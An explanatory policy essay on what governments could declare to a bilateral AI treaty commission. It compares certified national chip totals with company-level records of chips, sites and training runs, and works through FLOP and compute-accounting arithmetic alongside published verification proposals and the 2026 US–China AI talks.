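# Company Records or National Totals: What Governments Should Declare to an AI Treaty Commission

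## What an AI compliance declaration would contain and who could file it

A compliance declaration is a formal statement of facts that a party to an agreement gives the other parties so they can judge whether it is complying. States have exchanged such declarations about missiles, chemical plants and uranium for decades. If they agreed to limit the training of AI systems, or the computing power used for it, they would want similar declarations, because little of what matters is visible from outside. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show whether its machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

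The declarations would go to a commission staffed by officials from the two or few states that are party to the treaty. Delegations meet in private, compare the declarations with what their own governments already know, ask about discrepancies, and try to settle doubts before anyone makes a public accusation. Much of what they already know comes from "national technical means", the diplomats' term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools. Because such a commission is not a court, a government that finds the answers unsatisfying can usually do little more than press the matter politically or leave the agreement. New START, the last US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had such a commission, and a published draft agreement against superintelligence would create an international body to receive data on chips.

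A declaration can be incorrect, because something in it is false, or incomplete, because it omits something it should include. For example, a government might accurately describe the forty data centers it lists while hiding another.

### Training runs, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. A training run is one continuous process of computing those parameters from data. The developer feeds the model text or other material in small pieces called tokens, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

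The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the most common kind of model there is a handy approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate the correction. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

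The word "continuous" makes the definition hard to apply because developers pause runs, resume them, and then train the finished model further by other methods. An agreement that capped the size of a single run would need a rule for when several stages count as one. Otherwise, a developer could stay under any cap by pausing briefly between stages.

FLOP measure computing work done. Analysts measure the capacity to do that work by counting chips, which they convert to a common unit because chips differ widely in speed. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is crude because it ignores differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one because it has the same peak speed as the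 H100, but it has much more memory, which helps a great deal with some tasks. The parties would also have to agree on the type of arithmetic, because many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers.

Capacity and work are connected by simple multiplication:

FLOP in a period = H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of peak speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days yield about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chip counts therefore interest treaty negotiators, who can use them to estimate roughly the largest training run those chips could have carried out.

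### What a party might declare

A declaration would most obviously begin with chips. It could give their number and type, or even their serial numbers. Filings would also need a rule for whose chips they are, since many developers rent computing power from cloud providers, sometimes in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Without a rule, if a Singaporean company owned chips in Malaysia and a Chinese developer trained a model on them, all three governments might count those chips, or none might.

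The declaration would next list each data center's address, owner, electricity supply and installed chips. Site data are easier to check than a chip count alone because buildings and power lines don't move. With cooling and supporting equipment, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone looking at substations.

A declaration could also cover the runs themselves, giving each one's dates, its size in FLOP and the chips it occupied. A commission could then attempt compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses of the chips add up to what the chips could have done in the period. Finally, a party could declare the training code and data, or let inspectors see them. These would show things that no count of operations can, such as what the model was trained to do. But developers guard them most closely, and few negotiators would expect to get them.

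### Who files, and in what detail

Designing an AI declaration involves two separate choices, which discussions often merge by treating "company reporting" and "national reporting" as the two options. The first is who files the declaration, meaning who signs it, sends it and answers for it. The second is whether it gives data for each run or only for each site, each company or the whole country. A government can file data on each of its companies, or collect those data and pass on only the total.

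Existing arrangements fill all four boxes, though none is an agreement to limit AI. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must itself notify the European Commission (the EU's executive, not a treaty commission). Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare individual chemical plants, including those of private companies. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, governments report national figures for the production and trade of each controlled substance. In the remaining box, companies file but the recipients see only a total. No company knows its country's total, so an intermediary has to add up the figures and keep each company's confidential. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, does roughly this with chipmakers' sales.

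| | Data on each company, site or model | Totals only |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies file** | EU AI Act: developers notify the European Commission of individual large models | World Semiconductor Trade Statistics: chipmakers report sales, and the body publishes sums |
| **Governments file** | Chemical Weapons Convention: governments declare individual plants | Montreal Protocol: governments report national production and trade |

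Most of the disagreement is about what a declaration should contain. How well a declaration protects company secrets and exposes cheating depends far more on its contents than on who files it. But who files it also matters legally, because treaties bind states. If a government certifies a figure that turns out to be false, the other parties have a complaint against that government. If a company files the figure directly, its government can say that it was deceived too, unless the agreement makes it answerable for what its companies file.

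An invented country makes the difference in detail concrete. It has four AI developers, and between them they hold 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. If its government files a certified national total, the declaration might consist of one line:

*Computing capacity for AI on 31 December: 1,000,000 H100-equivalents.*

The table below shows the same facts filed as company records. The last column shows what an outsider would calculate from the formula above, assuming the chips run for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

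| Developer | Declared H100-equivalents | Possible computing in 90 days (10²⁷ FLOP, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 1.56 |
| B | 350,000 | 1.09 |
| C | 100,000 | 0.31 |
| D | 50,000 | 0.16 |
| **All four** | **1,000,000** | **3.11** |

Both versions can be completely accurate. Suppose the agreement forbids any single run above 10²⁷ FLOP. From the table, a commission can work out that Developer A could break the limit within the quarter and that Developer B could barely do so. Developer C would need about 290 days and Developer D well over a year and a half, unless they borrowed chips. The commission cannot work this out from the single line, which would be the same if one company owned all million H100-equivalents and so could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. If the agreement instead limits only the country's total computing capacity, the single line gives the commission the number it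 needs, provided the commission believes it.

Company records could go further and list individual runs. Developer C might report one run that used 80,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days at the same 40 percent utilization, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a little over half of what its chips could have done in the quarter. A commission would then want to know how the developer used the remaining capacity, which might well have gone to serving customers.

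Nothing in either version fixes the sender. The government could file the four-row table, or each developer could send in its own row.

### The position in December 2026

The most obvious AI agreements to consult do not require states to exchange compute data. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to report on how they have implemented it, but not on their chips or training runs. The AI Act places its duty to notify on developers rather than states. The United States and China, which any serious limit would have to include, have agreed to much less.

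The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in this series during trade negotiations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed in late September and led the governments to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) matches this in substance, but it refers to artificial intelligence rather than "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the same technology.

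Governments can exchange views without exchanging data. An incident channel does carry information, but only when one side alerts the other after something has gone wrong, whereas a declaration arrives on schedule whether or not anything has happened. Little about the channel has been specified so far. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident, although US officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats at talks before the summit. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, public statements in mid-November still gave no indication of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

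China's negotiators seem to have wanted more definite rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the November agenda that draws on conversations with people involved in the talks, lists as open points which events a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to. A duty to share specified information, with a consequence for withholding it, would resemble a declaration, but it would cover models that had escaped control rather than inventories of chips.

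US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the coming exchange more modestly. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting, and no outcome of one appears to be public. Bessent had tied the dialogue to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days after that meeting Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for November.

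The Shenzhen meeting added statements of principle. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. After returning, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese account mentions no military pledge, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how one would work. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's includes any exchange of figures on chips, data centers or training runs.

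A commission would also face political resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, welcomed the September dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). A bilateral body that receives declarations need not be global governance, since the United States and the Soviet Union ran one during the Cold War. Still, an administration with this concern is unlikely to volunteer its companies' records.

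Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both Chinese and Western scholars, examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and the computing infrastructure, and caution that these methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

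## The case for giving the commission each developer's records

Supporters of company records argue that what governments should declare depends on the rule the commission has to check. A national total is enough to check a cap on a country's chips, but not a cap on the size of any single training run, because even an accurate total adds all the runs together.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by researchers at the US research organization RAND, concludes that to check a cap on the chips someone owns, a commission needs only declarations of ownership and some way to find undeclared clusters. For most limits on how countries train or deploy models, it also needs declarations of how the chips were used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the same distinction, matching chip capacity to caps and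 work done over a period to thresholds for training runs.

Published proposals tend to limit training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give specific figures. All four would prohibit training above a set number of FLOP, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, and two would also prohibit computing speeds above a set level. The popularity of run limits doesn't make them the right choice. A negotiator who prefers a cap on chips can agree that the data should match the rules and still ask only for national totals.

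### One total, three possible quarters

The invented country's million H100-equivalents can do about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and the agreement again forbids any run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Here are three ways the quarter might have gone.

| What the chips did | Total FLOP | Largest run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| One run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ and sixteen of 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | No |
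| No training, only answering customers' questions | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | None | Yes |

The government could truthfully certify the same total in all three cases, even though the illegal run would occupy about 490,000 chips for the entire quarter. Better auditing of that total wouldn't help the commission, since the total is already correct.

Splitting the total by company narrows the search to the developers with enough chips to break the limit, but it doesn't show whether any of them did. Developer A, which owns half the country's chips, could have done the run of 1.5 × 10²⁷, or it could equally have done fifteen runs of 10²⁶. To find out which, the commission needs a list of A's runs and the size of each.

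The commission also needs to link records that belong to the same training run. Developer C could spend 300 days training one model, pass 10²⁷ FLOP near the end, and never report more than about 3 × 10²⁶ in a quarter. Each record therefore needs a name or number for the run that stays the same from one filing to the next. Rented chips cause a similar problem. As *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, a customer can spread its work over several cloud providers at once, and nobody will see the full amount unless the providers share information. A government could collect the providers' records and add them up itself, but the other side would then have to trust it to report the total honestly.

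### Compute accounting

A list of runs is of little use if the commission can't tell when one is missing. The main way to detect a missing run is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as keeping a register of what the chips did, checking the register, and showing that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

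Take Developer C, and suppose that all its chips sit in one data center. The commission begins with the supply: 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. Inspectors could check this with electricity meters on the servers. The developer then declares its uses, which in this example are one training run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a large amount of work for customers. Next, the commission estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, using a formula that Baker and colleagues set out:

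Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak does about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the training run accounts for 119 million chip-hours. Suppose the customer work accounts for another 80 million. The commission subtracts both from the supply.

| Developer C's quarter | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
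| Available | 216 |
| Explained by the training run | 119 |
| Explained by customer work | 80 |
| Unexplained | 17 |

The unexplained hours would be enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, the commission can ignore them, because they amount to less than 3 percent of the compute needed for an illegal run. A commission with a low limit needs much more exact accounts, because if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same hours could hide a run 24 times the limit.

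The weak point in this arithmetic is the 40 percent figure. If Developer C's engineers actually achieved 50 percent, the training run took only 95 million chip-hours, leaving 24 million that the developer could use in secret, enough for roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the commission assume every developer computes efficiently. This would disadvantage an honest developer with mediocre software, which would be credited with only 95 million of the 119 million chip-hours it really used. They suggest basing the assumption on the best efficiency developers achieve in practice, and perhaps helping less efficient developers catch up. They acknowledge that this help would be a transfer of technology, which is awkward between rivals.

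The accounts have to distinguish between uses because the same chips can do very different amounts of computation in the same time. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. A commission that knew only how long a country's chips had been running could misjudge how much computation they did by a factor of almost a hundred.

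The accounts also need data by site, mainly because inspectors visit particular buildings and read particular meters. If 5 percent of the hours at one data center are missing, the commission can ask its operator why. A 5 percent gap in the invented country's national account would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and could come from small measurement errors at forty data centers or from one hidden run.

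Outside measurements can't replace the declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring can find large clusters and give a rough FLOP figure, but power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. Outside measurements are more useful for testing a specific claim about what a cluster was doing, and researchers have begun to try such tests on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, and the recordings it cites include training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

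### What RAND's framework would have companies declare

Baker and colleagues would require declarations from organizations that own or use AI computing on a large scale, mainly the major developers and cloud providers. By "large scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, though they say a much higher threshold, hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical. The organizations would declare both their ownership and their use of computing clusters.

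An ownership declaration would cover both large clusters and large collections of chips spread over many places. A register of individual chips would make the declaration easier to check, though the RAND paper does not treat one as strictly necessary. A declaration of use is far more demanding. It would include the model's parameters, the training code, the training data, the data from the model's use, and technical details such as intermediate results and how heavily the hardware was used. The framework assumes technology that lets the commission run agreed tests on this material without getting a copy.

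Declarations of use are much more sensitive than declarations of ownership. They contain a developer's most valuable property, its models and algorithms, and anyone who obtained them would benefit at once. Ownership declarations describe data centers, and a competitor might learn something from them but could not run them as a product. The RAND paper concedes that an enemy could use them to choose military targets. It points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger, and says that deterrence and physical shielding would reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for declaring sites, but it doesn't support declaring code, because the superpowers did not include weapon designs when they exchanged base locations.

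An agreement that restricted only the development of models would require less information, because the commission would not have to check what each customer had asked. It could find out how much computing went into development and how much went elsewhere, and then examine only the development.

Company records can't do everything the framework requires. A commission has to establish that declared uses are accurate, that they are allowed, that declared clusters had no other large uses, and that no large clusters are missing from the declarations. Run records supply much of the evidence for the first three tasks but almost none for the last. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre likewise treats verifying declared training compute and ruling out undeclared runs as separate problems. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will choose the check it is most likely to pass,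 so a whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. A secret data center therefore defeats detailed declarations as thoroughly as it defeats national totals. Serial numbers would help somewhat, because they would reveal chips that left the factory but appear at no declared site.

### Article IV of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has drafted a full treaty that includes reporting on individual training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to receive declarations. Article IV of the draft treaty governs training.

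| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would both be illegal. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The separate limit on further training makes it harder to get around the cap by splitting a run into stages. A developer could still propose a series of small additions to one model, but the inspectors would see each request and could refuse it.

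With limits like these, a national total is nearly worthless as evidence. If the invented country put all its chips on one run, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes. A cheat could get there in 29 days with one thousand H100-equivalents, 0.1% of the national stock.

The report on a run must reach the technical body before the run starts and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff would examine the material under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure channel, with logs of who looked at what and protections against copying. If they don't get enough access, the body may refuse the run. It can also ask for more documents, and it would approve in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run.

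Code and data are on the list because Article IV regulates methods as well as size. Runs in the middle band may use only approved techniques, and a FLOP figure cannot show which techniques a developer used. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve each run in writing, and either side could withhold approval or demand changes. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. The technical body could ask for saved copies of the model during and at the end of training, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

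The technical body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China to support their own verification. Article IV does not specify what that information would include. For a developer in a third country, this sharing could matter more than the report itself. In the draft's introduction, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they think the alternative is much worse.

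Under the draft, each state party must report the relevant runs of "any entity within its jurisdiction". A developer might prepare the whole file, but its government would submit it and answer for it. The draft therefore combines government filing with data on each run. A separate article would have governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Together, the two articles would give the commission records of both the available computing hardware and the runs that use it.

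Naci Cankaya, also at MIRI, wants still finer evidence. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) expects that aggregate figures, including a single model's total FLOP, will not be enough to stop covert development. He would have the system record evidence that identifies every individual pass of data through a model, because the rules he has in mind include approving each system before deployment and banning certain uses. For a plain limit on the size of a run, the commission needs to know only a model's total FLOP, so his argument does not show that every agreement requires such fine detail. He himself asks readers whether the requirement is "trying too much". He would also keep the underlying records at the data center and give the other side only sealed digital fingerprints of them.

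### If the records are false

A developer can lie in its records, and a government that wants to cheat can tell it what to write. Cankaya's worst case assumes that a state and all its companies work together to deceive the other side. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Supporters of company records agree. They treat a record as a claim that the commission can test, and they argue that detailed claims are easier to test than vague ones.

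One way the commission can test a declared run is to recompute random segments on machines that both sides trust and compare the results. A small sample can catch a large lie. If a developer has faked 100 segments and the commission repeats each segment with a probability of 3 percent, the chance that it misses every fake is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This assumes that a repeated fake always fails, which is optimistic. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct false results that pass, and that the commission would need further tests to catch them. Recomputing segments also requires access to code, which Scher and Thiergart write could, in some futures, be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

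The commission can also check a developer's record against other sources. Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud provider would check that notice before releasing the chips. The developer could then file a false record only if the provider helped or was negligent. An engineer who worked on a training run knows whether the declared dates and number of chips are roughly right, and Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff check the declarations about their own work in private interviews. Hardly anyone could do the same for a national total. Network traffic could provide another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data center, which the operator would later have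 to match to its declared work.

A determined state could still prepare a consistent set of lies, but more detailed declarations would force it to coordinate more people and forge more evidence. Cankaya argues that cheating doesn't have to be impossible. A state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time, so it will hold back if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the harm it would suffer, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

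Honest records will sometimes fail a test too, because of a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. A commission that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that the commission first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular company or site more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases. Company records make the second step possible, because the commission can ask what one data center was doing in the second week of March and the government can answer without defending its whole industry.

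## The case for national totals certified by governments

Some limits on AI would apply to a country's total stock of chips, and for those a government could certify a single total to the commission. The legal arguments for this approach show that governments should do the filing, but only the practical arguments, which concern speed and secrecy, favor a single figure over a longer document.

### Why a government might send one number

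Treaties bind states, and international law doesn't normally treat a private company's conduct as its government's, but a figure that a government certifies is the government's own statement. How much this matters depends on the treaty's wording. A government that only has to pass on its companies' reports in good faith hasn't broken the treaty if those companies deceive it. If the treaty requires the declaration to be accurate, the government has good reason to check it before signing, however long it is.

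A total saves time because negotiators have less to define. To declare totals, they must agree on which chips count, how to convert them to H100-equivalents and when to count them. To exchange records of training runs, they would also have to agree on when several stages make up one run, how to prove its size, who may read the files and what to do about leaks. Companies would probably also fight harder against an agreement to exchange records. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against a protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had no model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after it was founded.

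Negotiators may later lose some of the time they saved. Suppose a country has 600,000 H100s and 200,000 newer chips that the treaty counts as two each, which makes 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. If engineers later show that the newer chip should count as 2.5, the total should be 1,100,000, but the commission can't calculate that from the single total it holds. A separate national figure for each type of chip would solve the problem without revealing anything about a particular company.

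A total also lets a government count chips that it would rather not discuss, such as any owned by its armed forces or, in China, any that a developer bought in breach of US export controls. The government can include both without saying who has them. If it also filed company records, the other government could subtract the companies' chips from the total and learn how many the state kept for itself.

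### Certifying countries instead of companies

Two published proposals come close to this position, though neither relies on a national total alone. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose the first, jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Detailed supervision would stay with a domestic regulator, and an International AI Organization would judge the regulator. The organization would certify states, not companies or AI projects.

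Under the scheme, each state first writes minimum standards into its own law. The paper sketches one possible version, with three kinds of license. A developer would need the first for any model above a set threshold, for instance 10²⁴ FLOP, and would tell its national regulator beforehand about the training procedure, the data and the hardware. Companies that train large models would need the second, and data centers above perhaps 1,000 chips would need the third. Data center operators would have to account for every data center chip they bought from manufacturers and report customers who were training frontier models. The international organization would then examine whether the state had adopted the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them.

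Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each government's system for overseeing its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues propose that states use trade similarly, by refusing imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and perhaps by refusing to export chips to those countries.

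The main reason for international inspectors to deal with national regulators rather than developers is secrecy. To judge whether an advanced system was safe, inspectors would need to see how its developer built it. Trager and colleagues think that international inspectors who saw this would probably spread the techniques. A domestic regulator could see the same material without taking it abroad.

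A certificate of this kind concerns the quality of a country's supervision, not how many chips the country has. It would work well alongside a national total, because a commission has more reason to believe a total if outsiders have examined the office that compiled it. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, whose chips a national total would have to include.

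Belfield proposes closer international oversight than Trager and colleagues do, but describes the difference as one of degree. Each country would have its own rules requiring developers to notify the government before large training runs, and auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centers. An International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, would harmonize these rules and monitor compliance. It would examine companies and computing clusters as well as governments, and might eventually inspect randomly chosen chips or racks at the largest sites.

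He comes closest to proposing certified totals in his paper when he suggests that the United States and its allies share "limited, aggregated information" about data centers and cloud computing jobs. He presents this as an early step, alongside a chip registry that could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He also thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Allies have other reasons to believe each other's figures, so his suggestion is weaker support for exchanging totals between rivals.

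Rival governments would probably disagree about which approach to use, and each might want one approach for itself and another for its rivals. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish checking a state directly from checking it through an intermediary such as its own regulator. They expect the state doing the checking to prefer the direct method, which gives more reliable information, and the state being checked to prefer the indirect one, which lets it protect its most valuable secrets. Under a reciprocal treaty, each government is in both positions, so Washington and Beijing would each like to send a total and receive company records. If neither will give up its own secrecy, they may settle on totals even though both would have liked to know more.

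### Rules that a total can check

The commission can use a national total to check a cap on a country's chips, a limit on growth, a fixed ratio between the parties' stocks or a schedule of reductions. If the invented country begins with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and may add 20 percent a year, the commission needs to know only whether next year's total exceeds 1,200,000. The parties could also agree to reopen negotiations when either side's stock passes a certain size, without prohibiting anything before then.

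A national total can check a cap on single training runs in a small country, but not in a large one, where it hides how the chips were used. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 79,000 H100-equivalents would need a full year to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If a country truthfully certifies 30,000, the commission knows that a run of that size would occupy all of them for more than two and a half years. It could reasonably leave that country's companies alone and request records only from countries with enough chips to finish such a run in a practical time. The threshold for requesting records should allow for companies running their chips more efficiently, since at 60 percent of peak speed about 53,000 chips could finish the run in a year.

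Rules about national stocks have serious drawbacks. A cap on chips restricts a hospital's diagnostic software as much as a dangerous training run, since both need chips. It also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. A short declaration is not reason enough to choose such a rule if the goal is to limit dangerous models and leave other uses of AI alone.

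### From company ledgers to a signed figure

To certify a total, a government must first collect the details it intends to withhold from the commission. Companies would have to tell a national regulator how many chips of each type they own, where the chips are on the date of the count, and who rents them. The regulator would then audit the reports, add them up, have an official sign the total, and correct any errors found later.

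The audit has to look mainly for omissions, because a company that wanted to stay under a cap would leave chips out. Counting machines at declared sites would not reveal those chips. The regulator could do better by drawing 300 serial numbers at random from manufacturers' sales records and looking for each one in the companies' reports. If 1 percent of the chips sold were missing from the reports, the chance of detecting the omission would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This method would not catch chips that entered the country without appearing in any sales record.

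Adding up a country's chips is difficult because the total depends on the counting rule. For example, the same chips give three different totals if Developer A rents 100,000 of its 500,000 H100-equivalents to Developer B, Developer D keeps 20,000 of its 50,000 in another country, and a foreign cloud company has 60,000 in a data center in the invented country.

| Counting rule | National total (H100-equivalents) |
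|---|---|
| Every company reports all the chips it owns or rents | 1,160,000 |
| Count chips owned by the country's own companies | 1,000,000 |
| Count chips located in the country | 1,040,000 |

The largest figure is wrong because it counts A's rented chips twice. The other two are both correct, but a government that could choose between them each year could make its stock appear to shrink. Counting chips by location is the better rule for most purposes, because a chip is in only one place on the day of the count and the government there can send someone to inspect it.

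Counting chips by location misses those in countries outside the treaty, which matters a great deal if only the United States and China are parties. Each party could add a second line for chips its companies own in such countries. The invented country would then certify 1,040,000 chips at home and, if D's chips were in a country outside the treaty, 20,000 abroad. If a Chinese developer rented American-owned chips in Malaysia, the United States would list them and China would not. That is tolerable in a treaty that limits hardware, because the American owner can cut off its customer, but it would be misleading in a treaty that limits how much computing each country's developers use.

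The regulator must also add the government's own chips to the total. Existing AI laws are a poor basis for this because, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes, they frequently exempt defense and national security, and the rules that apply there instead are often unpublished. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of such an exemption. A civilian regulator that only added up company reports could, in good faith, certify a total that omitted every military data center. The certificate would therefore need a second signature, either from the defense ministry or from an official with authority over both the ministry and the regulator.

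Whoever signs the national total should state the method and margin of error with it. For a total of 1,040,000 H100-equivalents, a 2 percent margin is about 21,000. If the cap were 1,050,000, the country might be slightly over it without anyone knowing, so the parties would have to decide beforehand whether to judge compliance by the upper end of the range.

Governments will find mistakes after signing, and the treaty should make it easy to admit them, perhaps by treating voluntary corrections more gently than those that follow a challenge. Aviation offers an encouraging example. After a 2016 ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious safety concern, ICAO staff and experts from four countries provided training there, and the country resolved the problem. But a corrected total reveals little about the error. If the invented country raises its figure from 1,040,000 to 1,090,000, the commission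 can't tell whether an official mistyped a number or a company concealed a data center. It will ask for an explanation, and a convincing one will probably contain the kind of detail that the total was meant to keep private.

### Do governments have the data?

Most governments could not carry out the first step today. Under their AI laws, developers report mainly on safety practices and accidents, and seldom on chips.

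| Rule | What developers report | Amount of computing | Individual training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP; technical documents on request | Yes, for each model | Only as part of a model's documents |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, incidents, summaries of risk assessments | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus company ownership | No | No |
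| China's generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing for certain public services | No general duty | No general duty |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Large training runs, large clusters, safety test results | Yes, for each large cluster | Yes, above a threshold |

The AI Act goes furthest among the rules in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It must also keep documents that include the computing, time and energy used in training, and hand them over on request. These duties cover American models sold in Europe, but they do not give the Commission an inventory of anyone's chips. A separate EU energy law requires data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their installed power capacity and energy use, and the Commission publishes only aggregates, such as totals for each member state.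 This law shows that totals can be built from reports on individual sites, though it measures electricity and exempts defense facilities.

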